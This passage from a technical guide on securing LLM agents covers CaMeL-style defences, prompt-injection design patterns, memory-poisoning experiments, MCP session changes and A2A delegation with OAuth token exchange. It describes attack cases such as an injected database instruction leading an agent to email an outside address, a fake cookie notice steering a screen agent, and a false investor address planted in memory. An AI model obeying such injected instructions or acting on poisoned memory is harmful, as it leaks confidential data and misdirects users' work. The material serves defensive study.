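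However, a stronger model can't remove the main restriction. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads along the way. If the finance director asks the report agent to complete a checklist in a shared folder, the privileged model has to read the checklist to plan the work, but then anyone who can edit the folder can give it instructions.

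### Later work on CaMeL

CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it may refuse the last step after the agent has spent an hour on the others. CaMeLoT adds a check before the first tool call. It converts the program into a map of every state it could reach and tests the map against rules such as:

AG(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", and the arrow means "only if". The rule therefore permits a program only if every email it could send goes to a recipient from a trusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. Nikolaou and colleagues' method can also require something to happen eventually, such as the agent closing every incident ticket it opens. The method has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as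 who may read a particular record, still need a check while the program runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of several agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker's instruction in the database reached the notification agent as part of that request. The notification agent trusted the request and added an email to an outside address, even though every agent was following CaMeL's rules.

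Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data to the next agent through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who deliberately targets the handover between agents. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, but this shortfall tended to shrink with more capable models.

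### Simpler designs that limit prompt injection

Many agents don't need a custom interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs, all meant to prevent untrusted material from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it. The researchers accept that agents built this way can't do every task.

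| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Influence the choice only through the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading outside data. | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get a document wrongly included or excluded |
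| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text. The planner handles the results only as named variables. | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before the system reads any outside data. CaMeL is an example. | Change data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply. | Influence the steps before the removal |

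The report agent could use map-reduce for its competitor research. A separate model would read each web page and return one number, and the host would reject anything that wasn't a number within a plausible range. A hostile page could then distort a price but couldn't add a sentence to the email. The designs can also be combined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten kinds of agent. They consider three designs for an email and calendar assistant, but list only the dual LLM for a software engineering agent, whose work is much less predictable.

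### Agents that click and type

Some older applications offer no tools, so the agent has to use the screen as a person would. The host sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action such as a click. A click is harder for a policy to check than a call to `send_email`, which includes a recipient and a body. The click has only coordinates, and the same coordinates might close a window on one screen and delete a customer's account on the next.

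Anthropic doesn't let scripts call its screen and browser tools, so the host receives each action separately. This preserves their order in the log but doesn't show what a click will do. The host could use another model to interpret the screenshot, but an attacker who controls part of the page may be able to mislead that model too.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. A planner that never sees the screen writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice or a missing window. A separate vision model looks at the screen, finds buttons and answers yes-or-no questions, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design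 kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Some of the scores count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so they overstate how well an agent would do with only one attempt.

An attacker can't add new steps to such a plan but can steer the agent into the wrong branch. For example, an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues considered comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but an attacker can put the fake notice in both. They also considered asking a second vision model, but designed an attack that alters pixels to make the first model's answer look legitimate. They conclude that any defence against this kind of deception will be probabilistic, because policies based on a tool's meaning don't work for clicks.

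The remaining controls are mostly outside the screen. The agent can sign in with its own account, which the application limits to the records and actions the agent needs. If that account can't delete customer records, the delete button won't work, regardless of why the model clicked it. The agent can also work in a virtual machine that has no other accounts signed in and can reach only a few websites.

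For an agent that works only in a browser, a proxy can also check the web request that a click produces. Foerster and colleagues consider this approach natural for browsers but hard to extend to desktop programs, which have no equivalent point for intercepting actions. A company whose agent uses a desktop program could let it prepare a payment on the screen, then require an ordinary tool call or the bank's own approval process to release the payment, since the amount and recipient can be checked there. The log should keep a screenshot from before and after each action, because a list of coordinates wouldn't show an investigator what the agent clicked.

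## Controlling what an agent remembers

A policy engine that follows an agent's path normally starts a new record for each task. If the report agent saved a fact from a web page in April and uses it in July, the July record contains a memory lookup and an email but no web page, so a rule about outside sources has nothing to match. To apply the rule in July, a company has to store each memory's source for as long as it keeps the memory.

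### What an agent can keep

When a session ends, the host discards the current context except for any part that has been copied into storage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the stored material into facts, records of past work and procedures.

| Kind | Example for the report agent | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The customer records it has just read | The error can affect this session only |
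| Saved fact | An investor's email address | The agent uses the wrong address whenever it writes to that investor |
| Record of past work | A note that last quarter's report went out without a second check and nobody objected | The agent repeats a bad method |
| Saved procedure | The steps for preparing and sending the report | Every later report includes the bad step |

Dash and colleagues consider procedures the more damaging target, because they directly govern what the agent does. Some agents revise their procedures after each use. If a bad step causes no error, such an agent treats the run as a success and may build later steps around the bad one. A saved procedure works much like a skill from an outside publisher, but the agent writes it during a task, so nobody reviews it unless the company adds a review.

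### One false address, from April to July

Suppose that in April the report agent reads an outside web page that gives a false email address for one of the company's investors. The address then passes through four stages.

1. Writing. Dash and colleagues identify four ways for material to enter long-term memory. Text in the context may tell the agent to save something, or the developer's standing instructions may tell it to keep whatever seems useful. The host may also summarize a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, and the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure. Here the agent follows a standing instruction to keep investor contacts up to date.
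2. Storage. Depending on its design, the host keeps the whole passage, extracts a single fact or adds the address to a summary. It may not keep the location of the web page.
3. Retrieval. In July an employee asks the agent to send out the quarterly report. The host searches the memory for related items and places the address in the context.
4. Use. The model reads the address beside the employee's request and puts it in the email call.

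Under the company's rule for this situation, the agent may not email company data to an address from an outside source until a person has confirmed the address. The rule works only if the store keeps a provenance label, which records where the item came from and how sensitive it is.

| Event | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| April: the agent reads the page | The engine records an outside source in April's path | The same |
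| April: the agent saves the address | The store keeps only the address | The store adds "outside web page, unconfirmed", the page's location and the date |
| July: the agent retrieves the address | July's path contains an internal memory lookup | The engine copies the label into July's path |
| July: the agent proposes the email | The rule finds no outside source, and the email goes out | The rule matches, and the engine pauses the email |

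The host has to attach the label, because models cannot reliably identify the source of a statement in a crowded context. The label also has to stay attached to the address when the agent passes it to a tool. If the label covered only July's context as a whole, the engine would have to pause every email in the session. CaMeL tracks individual values this way within one program, and a memory store would have to preserve those labels between programs.

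Summaries are the weak point of labeling because each one needs the most restrictive label among its source documents. After a few months, nearly every note may count as both confidential and unconfirmed, and the engine would pause almost everything. The host can slow this buildup by summarizing outside material separately from the company's own.

### Experiments on corrupted memory

Early studies showed that attacks on memory could work under favourable conditions. AgentPoison (2024) planted false records in an agent's memory or document store, but the attacker needed direct access to the system. With MINJA (2025), the attacker could be an ordinary user of a shared agent, whose questions led the agent to store false records that later affected other people. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), MINJA's reported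 success rates were more than 95% for planting records and, on most datasets, over 70% for changing later answers.

Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, trying to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. They then added six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, and the rates fell to under 7% and zero. The agent retrieved the three memories most similar to each question, and with GPT-4o-mini the legitimate ones usually ranked above the false ones. When the agent retrieved ten memories, the rates rose to 38% and 27%.

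The test used one pair of patients, small models and a search method that compares spelling, not meaning. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That seems too optimistic, because the difficulty depends on how many genuine memories concern the same subject. If the report agent has never written to a particular investor, it has no genuine memory of that investor's address to retrieve instead of a false one.

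*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also questions how realistic the earlier attacks were. In many, the attacker had direct access to the memory or the agent. One attack carried out through tools worked only if the agent stored the same material hundreds of times, which a simple duplicate check would prevent.

Dash and colleagues assumed a more plausible attacker, who can only place material in what the agent reads, such as documents, emails and web pages. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. In each case, they checked whether the agent had saved the false item and, if so, whether it acted on the item in a new session.

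| Result, averaged across types of attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the item | 34% | 67% |
| The agent later acted on an item it had saved | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened (the two rates multiplied for each type of attack) | About 5% | About 43% |

HERMES saves material more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Both systems ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so their design probably explains most of the difference. The rates are less reliable because, for email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers supplied the material as labelled text instead of having the agent fetch it.

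*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest comparison of defences, testing ten models on 1,227 cases. In some cases, a single saved item is harmful by itself. In others, several items that look harmless cause damage when the agent retrieves them together, or an item has no effect until a particular situation arises. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended.

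| Defence | Single item | Combined items | Dormant item | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Ranking memories by the reliability of their source | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Checking consistency before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 had the highest rate of the ten models, at 67%, so a more capable model gave no protection. Gao and colleagues kept only cases that an agent could save, so the figures overstate how often a real attacker would get an agent to save their material. Material from tools and other agents caused more corruption than material from users.

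A check at the time of saving works well against a single harmful item, but it cannot take into account what the agent will later retrieve alongside an item, or when. Ranking items by source did little against single and dormant items. A low-ranked address is still in the store, and if it is the only address for that investor, the agent will probably use it. The rule in the July example is stricter because it stops the email, but Gao and colleagues did not test such a rule. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking provenance but did not test it either, so the support for labels is still mainly reasoning.

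Filters that look for suspicious text can miss a false address because it looks like any other address. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and the best caught 84% of items with recognizable attack patterns but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information. Asking a model to score each memory's trustworthiness can be too strict or too lenient. In one of Sunil and colleagues' tests, the defence using GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidate memories. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score, although 54 of the 82 were malicious.

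### Choosing the rules for a memory store

In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the combined defence reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But those tasks just left out the attacker's item, so they are weak evidence of how much an agent loses when a strict filter refuses useful outside facts. A company has to estimate that loss for its own agent. Reasonable settings for the report agent might look like this.

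| Decision | Setting | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | The agent may save facts, but only a finance employee may add or change a procedure. | The agent can't improve its own methods without help. |
| Which sources it may save | Company databases, statements by the user, and dated prices from approved websites | The agent has to look up other outside information each time. |
| Whether saving needs review | A person checks contact details, payment details and procedures. | New contacts are unavailable until someone has checked them. |
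| How to separate users | Each employee has a private store, and the agent's owner controls a small shared one. | Colleagues have to teach the agent the same preferences separately. |
| When items expire | Prices expire after a quarter, and contacts after a year unless someone reconfirms them. | The agent loses correct facts that it rarely needs. |

The review should cover only a few kinds of notes, because an agent may save dozens in a day. The investor's address needs checking because it determines where confidential data goes, while a preference for blue charts can do little harm.

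Separating users matters most where shared memory seems most valuable. In Sunil and colleagues' hospital example, all staff use one store because one doctor's question may help another, but a false record created by one user can then affect every patient's care. Letting only a designated person write to the shared store keeps much of the benefit.

Expiry limits how long a false item can cause harm, but it wouldn't have caught the investor's address, which was only three months old in July. A shorter expiry period for contacts would catch more false addresses, but employees would have to reconfirm many correct ones. The company also has to choose between loading memories into every session and searching for them when needed. Given the OpenClaw and HERMES results, searching is the safer default, although the agent may fail to look up something relevant.

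### Deleting an item and restoring an earlier state

Suppose the company discovers the false address in August. The agent had already copied it into a contact summary in May and, in June, into a procedure for sending the report. Deleting the April item would leave both copies in place.

To find the copies, the host must record with each new item which earlier items and sources the agent was using at the time. The company can then remove the address in five steps.

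1. Suspend the April item so that no session can retrieve it.
2. Follow the records forward to every item that the agent derived from it.
3. Delete those items, or rebuild them from their remaining sources. The contact summary, for instance, is still useful without the one address.
4. Clear copies from search indexes and caches, and restart any session that already has the address in its context.
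5. List the actions that relied on the address. Deletion can't recall the July email, so someone has to deal with its consequences.

It is hard to decide what counts as derived. If the host lists everything in the context as a source for each new item, most of the memory soon becomes linked, and deleting one web page could erase everything the agent learned that day. If the host lists only the sources the model cites, it will miss some. A workable compromise is to record the full list, automatically delete the linked items that contain the false value, and have a person review the other linked items.

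Gao and colleagues' results suggest that removing harmful items works once a company has found them. The researchers took the items they already knew were harmful out of what the agent retrieved and ran the same tasks again. Of the corrupted answers, 96% became correct in the single-item cases, 89% where items combined and 92% where an item had been dormant.

If the company knows only roughly when the trouble began, it can restore the memory from before that date, either from regular snapshots or by rebuilding the earlier state from a log of every change. Restoring the state of early April would also remove everything legitimate that the agent had learned since. If the items are labeled by source, the company can add back those that came from its own databases and employees.

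An old snapshot may contain personal data that someone has since asked the company to erase. The company should keep a list of deleted items' identifiers, without their contents, and use it to remove those items from a restored snapshot before the agent starts work again. It should also record which version of the memory the agent is using, since the definition hash doesn't cover the store's contents. Procedures should have their own version history so that the company can reverse June's change to one procedure without changing anything else.

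### Personal data and inferred memories

An agent can also remember things that nobody told it. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes an assistant that helps a user find a physical therapist and later refers to that request while helping them apply for disability accommodations. An agent might also infer stress or anxiety from a calendar and the tone of emails. MCP, the protocol to which the brief attributes this shared memory, only carries requests and results. Hosts and servers store the data, so a company has to set its limits there.

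The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to inferences about a person as well as to facts that the person has supplied. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the Nowak case (2017) that this can include opinions and assessments. A customer can therefore generally ask what an agent has inferred about her, have errors corrected and, with some exceptions, have the inferences deleted. Her right to move data to another service covers only data that she provided.

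An inference is harder to correct than a fact such as an address. If the report agent has noted that a customer "is probably in financial difficulty", there may be no document that could confirm or refute it. It is often simpler to delete the note, or to tell the agent not to save guesses about health, finances or mood. The agent will then be less able to anticipate what people want.

New America argues that agents strain three principles of privacy law. One request can start actions across many services that the user never sees, which weakens her consent. Agents combine data for purposes nobody specified in advance, although the GDPR requires specific purposes. Agents also work better with more data, but the law requires companies to keep only the data they need.

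A company can address part of this by adding a purpose to each provenance label and refusing retrieval for any other purpose. A credit agent could then retrieve a note that a customer pays late, but a marketing agent could not. This restriction removes some of the convenience that leads companies to share memory between products. If two products do share it, every copy has to include the label, and the receiving product has to apply later deletions. Letting the second product query the original store is safer than giving it a copy, because a deletion then takes effect for both.

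### The end of MCP sessions

Tool servers also keep information between calls. Suppose the finance server can freeze the second-quarter ledgers so that every figure in the report comes from the same moment. When the agent requests a total, the server has to identify which frozen copy to use.

Before July 2026, an MCP server could attach this information to a session. The server issued a session identifier, and the client returned it in a header with every request, so the model didn't see it. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the opening handshake was mandatory but session identifiers were optional for servers. The July revision removed both. The finance server now offers a tool such as `create_snapshot`, which returns a `snapshot_id`. The model reads this identifier in the result and passes it as an ordinary argument in later calls.

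*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, gives the maintainers' case. They objected mainly that a session had no predictable length. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as they were running. A server's developer therefore couldn't know whether a frozen ledger would disappear before the next call or be shared by several unrelated conversations.

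Everything in a session also had to have the same scope. In Alexander's example, several agents shopping for one order need a shared basket but separate browsers. With explicit identifiers, the coordinating agent can give them all the same `basket_id` and let each create its own `browser_id`. The identifiers remain in the saved conversation, so a user can resume the work after restarting the application. Without sessions, a client can also reuse one tool list for all its agents instead of fetching it for each.

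Some object that a model might copy an identifier wrongly or lose it when the host summarizes a long conversation. Alexander answers that models already handle file paths and web addresses reliably, and that a careless summary would also lose track of what was in a session. Servers can no longer clean up when a session ends, but Alexander argues that they already relied on expiry times because sessions rarely ended at a useful moment. These arguments are based on experience, without measurements of how often models lose identifiers.

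The proposal includes a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the application made no reference to session identifiers, and 2.5% used them to store application data. This suggests that few projects need a redesign, although the survey counted code repositories and did not measure how many people use each server.

Visible identifiers are easier to log, but they end up in more places, including chat histories, other agents' instructions and saved memories. Hidden identifiers weren't necessarily safer. Alexander notes that MCP's Python kit accepted a session identifier without checking that it belonged to the caller. Akamai, which sells security services, considers the problem of protocol session hijacking solved but warns that developers must now build the security boundaries themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation says an identifier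 must not become "a magic token with unlimited power".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity. The finance server's developers can follow this rule and Alexander's advice by adding these checks.

1. Verify the access token on every request and take the user's identity from it, never from an argument that the model supplies.
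2. Store each frozen ledger under both the user's identity and the `snapshot_id`, and refuse the identifier if anyone else presents it.
3. Generate identifiers at random so that nobody can guess the next one.
4. Give each identifier an expiry time, put that time in the tool's description, and return a clear error afterwards so that the model knows to create a new one.

A server without sign-in can't perform the first two checks, so anyone who obtains an identifier can use it. Alexander recommends giving these identifiers at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime, much like a password-reset link. Servers without sign-in are poorly suited to storing confidential ledgers.

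The checks leave gaps. If an employee runs two agents, both may act under her identity, and either could use the other's frozen ledger. The server can prevent this by also storing the agent's own identifier. MCP treats a `snapshot_id` as ordinary text, so a gateway can't recognize it automatically. The company should note in its tool registry which arguments refer to stored data. Deleting a conversation or a memory removes the agent's copy of the `snapshot_id`, but the frozen ledger stays on the server until it expires or someone deletes it.

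Other information now travels in requests too. If a server needs the user's confirmation during a call, it can return a value called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the answer. In the example published with the Model Context Protocol release candidate, a user confirms the deletion of three files, and anyone can decode the value and read the file names. Unless the server signs this value or checks it again, a dishonest client could change the list after the user agrees.

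Long-running jobs work the same way. The server returns a task identifier, and as Jaiswal explains, a different copy of the client can use it to resume checking on the job after a lost connection. The July revision removed the request that listed a server's tasks, because without sessions the server couldn't safely limit the list to the right caller. The host therefore has to store each task identifier outside the model's context, or it may be unable to find a job it needs to cancel.

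## Passing work and authority between agents

When the report agent delegates competitor research to a vendor's agent, it sends a request and perhaps some data. If it asks another agent inside the company to analyse the ledgers, it also has to give that agent access to them. A2A standardizes how agents exchange requests and results. Other standards cover how to grant access, and the company has to decide how much access to pass on.

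### An A2A exchange, step by step

Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the competitor research would proceed as follows.

1. The report agent's client reads the vendor's agent card. It can fetch the card from the standard path, search a catalogue or use an address that a developer has configured.
2. The client obtains a credential outside A2A, for example through OAuth, and attaches it to every request. The connection must be encrypted, and the vendor's agent must authenticate each request. A2A also permits plain API keys, so a vendor can follow the protocol and still use long-lived credentials.
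3. The client sends a message asking for the current prices of five products. A message can contain text, a file, a link or structured data.
4. The vendor's agent either replies at once or creates a task and returns its identifier. The client can then ask for the task's state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates or give the vendor a web address to notify.
5. The vendor's agent works on the task. It may pause to ask for information or authorization.
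6. The vendor's agent returns the prices as an artifact and marks the task as completed.

While the vendor's agent works, the company can often observe only the task's state, so the host needs a response for each state.

| State | Meaning | Sensible response by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The vendor's agent has received the task or started it. | Apply the company's own time limit. |
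| Input required | The vendor's agent has a question. | Check the answer as a new outgoing message, because the question may invite the model to disclose confidential data. |
| Authorization required | The vendor's agent needs a credential or an approval. | Send the request to the policy engine, not to the model alone. |
| Completed | The vendor's agent reports that it has finished. | Check the result before using it. |
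| Failed, canceled or rejected | The task ended without being completed. | Record what data the vendor has already received. |

The company should keep its own copy of every message, because the vendor's agent decides which messages to store in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some updates. If the vendor's agent replies without creating a task, the company has no task to look up later. Results belong in artifacts, so a warning that a price is only an estimate should go there too.

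An artifact may contain a link instead of the data. In one of the specification's examples, the link to a finished image includes an access token. Because the vendor chooses where such links lead, the host should fetch them through the same proxy as its other web requests. It should also remove any access token before logging the link.

### What A2A leaves to each party

A vendor can sign its agent card, but A2A doesn't require it. To sign, the vendor removes the signature field, puts the rest of the card into a standard form with sorted fields and no extra spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since. If the card says the agent deletes customer data after a day, the signature proves only that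 the vendor made this claim. The company needs a contract, an audit or its own tests to find out whether the claim is true.

The public card may also be incomplete, because an agent can offer a more detailed card after the client signs in, and different clients may receive different versions. A reviewer should therefore fetch the card with the report agent's own credentials and store a hash of it, as with a tool definition.

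AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a further check, in which AGNTCY issues a signed "badge" containing an agent's card. Another organization can verify the badge without a prior relationship. The badge establishes who published the agent, but AGNTCY acknowledges that the organization still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer.

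A larger problem for a gateway is that an A2A request doesn't name the operation. An MCP call contains a tool name such as `send_email`, which a rule can match. The vendor's card lists named skills, but the A2A request contains only a message, and the vendor's agent decides what to do by reading it. To allow price research and refuse everything else, a gateway has to interpret the message too.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The receiving agent could then refuse a request outside its rules before calling any tools. The declaration must only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a hostile agent could grant itself authority by declaring it. The receiving agent must also compare the declaration with the work it performs, because the sender may have misdescribed the request.

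| Matter | What A2A settles | What it leaves to the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Its format, and how to sign it | Whether its claims are true |
| Access to tasks | The agent must check every request and show callers only the tasks they may see | Who may see which tasks |
| Requested work | How to send a message | Which operation the message asks for |
| Authorization during a task | How to pause and pass the request back | What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
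| Limits on the work | Nothing beyond the task's states | Whether the other agent obeys them |

The last row matters most for an outside agent. The report agent can tell the vendor's agent not to store the product list or share it with anyone, but A2A gives the company no way to check whether it complies. The dependable control is to send only data the company could tolerate the vendor keeping.

### When an agent needs more authority partway through

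AGNTCY gives the example of an engineer who asks a coordinating agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed and to fix it if that is safe. The coordinating agent passes the work to a specialist agent, which reads the logs and concludes that restarting the payments service would help. The specialist is allowed to read logs, but restarting the service requires approval.

The specialist moves its task to the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and includes a message that names the restart. The coordinating agent can then move its own task to the same state, so the request reaches the engineer. She sees the proposed restart beside the goal she set and can judge whether the restart serves that goal.

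A2A standardizes this pause but not the permission that follows. According to the current draft text that AGNTCY quotes, an agent must not treat the change of state as authorization for any operation. It also must not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the credential's issuer, the agent's own software or an extension specifies that it does. If the service fails again after the restart, the specialist may therefore need a new approval.

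The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending a credential directly to the specialist agent that needs it. If the credential travels back through the chain instead, every agent along the way may be able to read it. Developers who send it through the chain should encrypt it and bind it to the specialist, so that no other agent can use it. With direct delivery, the specialist may resume work without the coordinating agent detecting it, so the coordinating agent should subscribe to updates before it passes on the request.

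AGNTCY says three parts of this arrangement don't yet exist: the declared operation, a link between its own approval system and A2A's paused state, and a standard credential tied to one task. Its software can already check every call against a list of permitted tools, but that list is set for the agent and doesn't change from task to task. AGNTCY is developing the missing parts, so it has an interest in presenting them as important, but the quoted A2A text supports its description of the gap.

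### Recording who acts for whom

A delegation chain forms when one agent passes work to another, which passes part of it to a third. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes a request that goes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialized agent and finally to an outside service. The service may be able to identify only the agent that contacted it, not the person or the personal agent.

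OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, can keep this information. An agent sends the authorization server a token representing the person or agent whose authority it wants to use, along with a credential that identifies itself. The server returns a new token whose `sub` field identifies the person the work is for and whose `act` field identifies the agent now acting. When that agent delegates in turn, the server can place the old `act` field inside the new one, which preserves the order of the chain.

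RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the person, so a service that receives it can't tell that an agent is involved. The company should therefore configure its authorization server to include the `act` field whenever an agent requests an exchange.

### Three agents and ten minutes of access

Suppose that in October the report agent needs an analysis agent to explain a fall in third-quarter revenue, and the analysis agent needs a chart agent to draw the monthly totals. The report agent is allowed to read customer records and ledgers and to send email. All three agents belong to the company and use the same authorization server.

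1. At 10:00 the report agent exchanges its token for a narrower one. The new token permits only reading the third-quarter ledgers and expires at 10:10. A field called `may_act` names the analysis agent as the party that may act under it, and the token is valid only at the authorization server.
2. The report agent sends the new token to the analysis agent with the request.
3. The analysis agent presents the token and its own credential to the authorization server. It receives a token for the finance server that names it as the acting agent and the report agent as the previous one.
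4. At 10:04 the analysis agent starts the same procedure for the chart agent and asks for ten more minutes. The server refuses to extend the time, so the chart agent's token also expires at 10:10.
5. The chart agent reads the ledgers. At 10:11 the finance server would refuse it.

In simplified form, the chart agent's token contains this information:

```
{
  "sub": "finance employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "chart agent",
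    "act": {
      "sub": "analysis agent",
      "act": { "sub": "report agent" }
    }
  },
  "permission": "read third-quarter ledgers",
  "expires": "10:10"
}
```

At each exchange, the authorization server applies two rules:

new permissions = requested ∩ permissions in the old token ∩ permissions registered for the new agent

new expiry = the earlier of the requested expiry and the old token's expiry

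The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in every list. If the analysis agent asks for email access, the server refuses because the old token doesn't include it, even if the agent is allowed to send email in its other work. If the register permits the chart agent to see only monthly totals, it receives only those totals, even though the analysis agent can read every entry.

RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide what to issue and doesn't impose these rules, so a careless configuration could give the chart agent more authority than the report agent started with. A company can test for this by having the analysis agent request email access, the second-quarter ledgers and an extra hour, all of which the server should refuse.

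Under RFC 8693, a service may base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the agent now acting. The earlier agents listed in the nested fields are for information only. If the company wants to bar a particular agent from any chain that reaches the ledgers, the authorization server must therefore apply that rule before it issues the token.

Ten minutes is short compared with some current practice. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store tokens that last four months for agents to use. The group recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes. Short lifetimes are especially useful in a chain, because canceling the report agent's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. With the settings above, any derived token stops working by 10:10. However, a task that pauses for approval may need new tokens when it resumes.

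An agent can keep data it has already read after its access expires. At 10:11 the analysis agent can no longer open the ledgers, but it may still have the figures in its context or memory. The request and the result therefore have to carry the provenance labels for those figures.

A narrow token also can't stop an agent from asking a more powerful one to act for it. The analysis agent can't send email, but it could return its analysis with a request to forward the ledgers to an outside address. If the report agent complies, it sends the email using its own valid permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority misuses it on behalf of one without it. The report agent's policy engine has to treat the request as data from another agent and apply its usual rule about outgoing email.

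### Where the chain loses an identity

The record in the token is complete only if every agent performs its own exchange. The report agent can more easily give the analysis agent a copy of the token it already has. That request also succeeds, so the developers may not notice the skipped exchange.

| What the analysis agent presents | Who appears in the finance log | What the analysis agent can do |
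|---|---|---|
| Its own exchanged token | The analysis agent, acting after the report agent for the employee | Read the third-quarter ledgers until 10:10 |
| The report agent's original token | The report agent, acting for the employee | Read customer records and all ledgers and send email until that token expires |
| The employee's password | The employee | Anything her account permits |

In the middle row, the company loses both the limit and the identity. If the analysis agent exports the wrong ledger, an investigator will examine the report agent, whose log doesn't show the export. The OpenID Foundation's group reports cases like the last row, such as insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters.

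Proof of possession partly closes this gap by requiring each request to be signed with the report agent's private key, so the analysis agent can't use a copied token. But the report agent could still sign requests for the analysis agent and pass back the answers, and the finance server would record only the report agent. The company therefore needs to record each handover as well as each token, so that an investigator can see that the analysis agent requested the data even if another agent fetched it.

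The nested `act` fields name the agents but don't record what the employee asked for. Transaction tokens, proposed in an IETF draft, would add that context. AGNTCY describes them as carrying information about a chain of calls within a single trust domain, which the services along the way can't change. A company might use one to carry the original request, "prepare the third-quarter report", from the report agent through to the ledger database. Because the tokens are limited to one trust domain, they would suit the three internal agents better than the vendor's agent. Another draft covers sharing authorization information across domains, but it is also unfinished.

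### The information barrier

Two agents can break a rule together even when their identities are correct and their tokens are narrow. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial institution that separates its advisory staff, who know about pending deals, from its traders. The advisory agent may read deal files and ask other agents for help. The trading agent may read trading data and answer questions from colleagues. A third rule forbids combining information from the two sides.

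Suppose the advisory agent reads a file about a planned takeover and then asks the trading agent about recent activity in the target company's shares.

| Step | The agents' own rules | What the shared record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory agent reads the deal file. | Its rules permit this. | The advisory agent now holds information from the deal side. |
| The advisory agent proposes a question to the trading agent. | Its rules permit delegation. | The question would cross the barrier, so the policy returns 1 and the engine blocks it. |
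| Without the block, the trading agent answers. | Its rules permit it to answer colleagues. | The advisory agent would hold information from both sides. |

The trading agent's log doesn't show the problem, because it doesn't mention the deal file. The advisory agent's log includes the file and the question, but checking those steps isn't enough without also knowing which side the other agent belongs to and what it has read. Kaptein and colleagues put these facts in the policy engine's shared record, Σ. For each active task, Σ holds the highest sensitivity of the data read, the barriers involved and the delegations between agents.

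The engine has to block the question before delivering it. The example focuses on the trading agent's reply, but the question itself could reveal the deal by naming a company that nobody has publicly linked to a takeover. Blocking the question prevents both disclosures.

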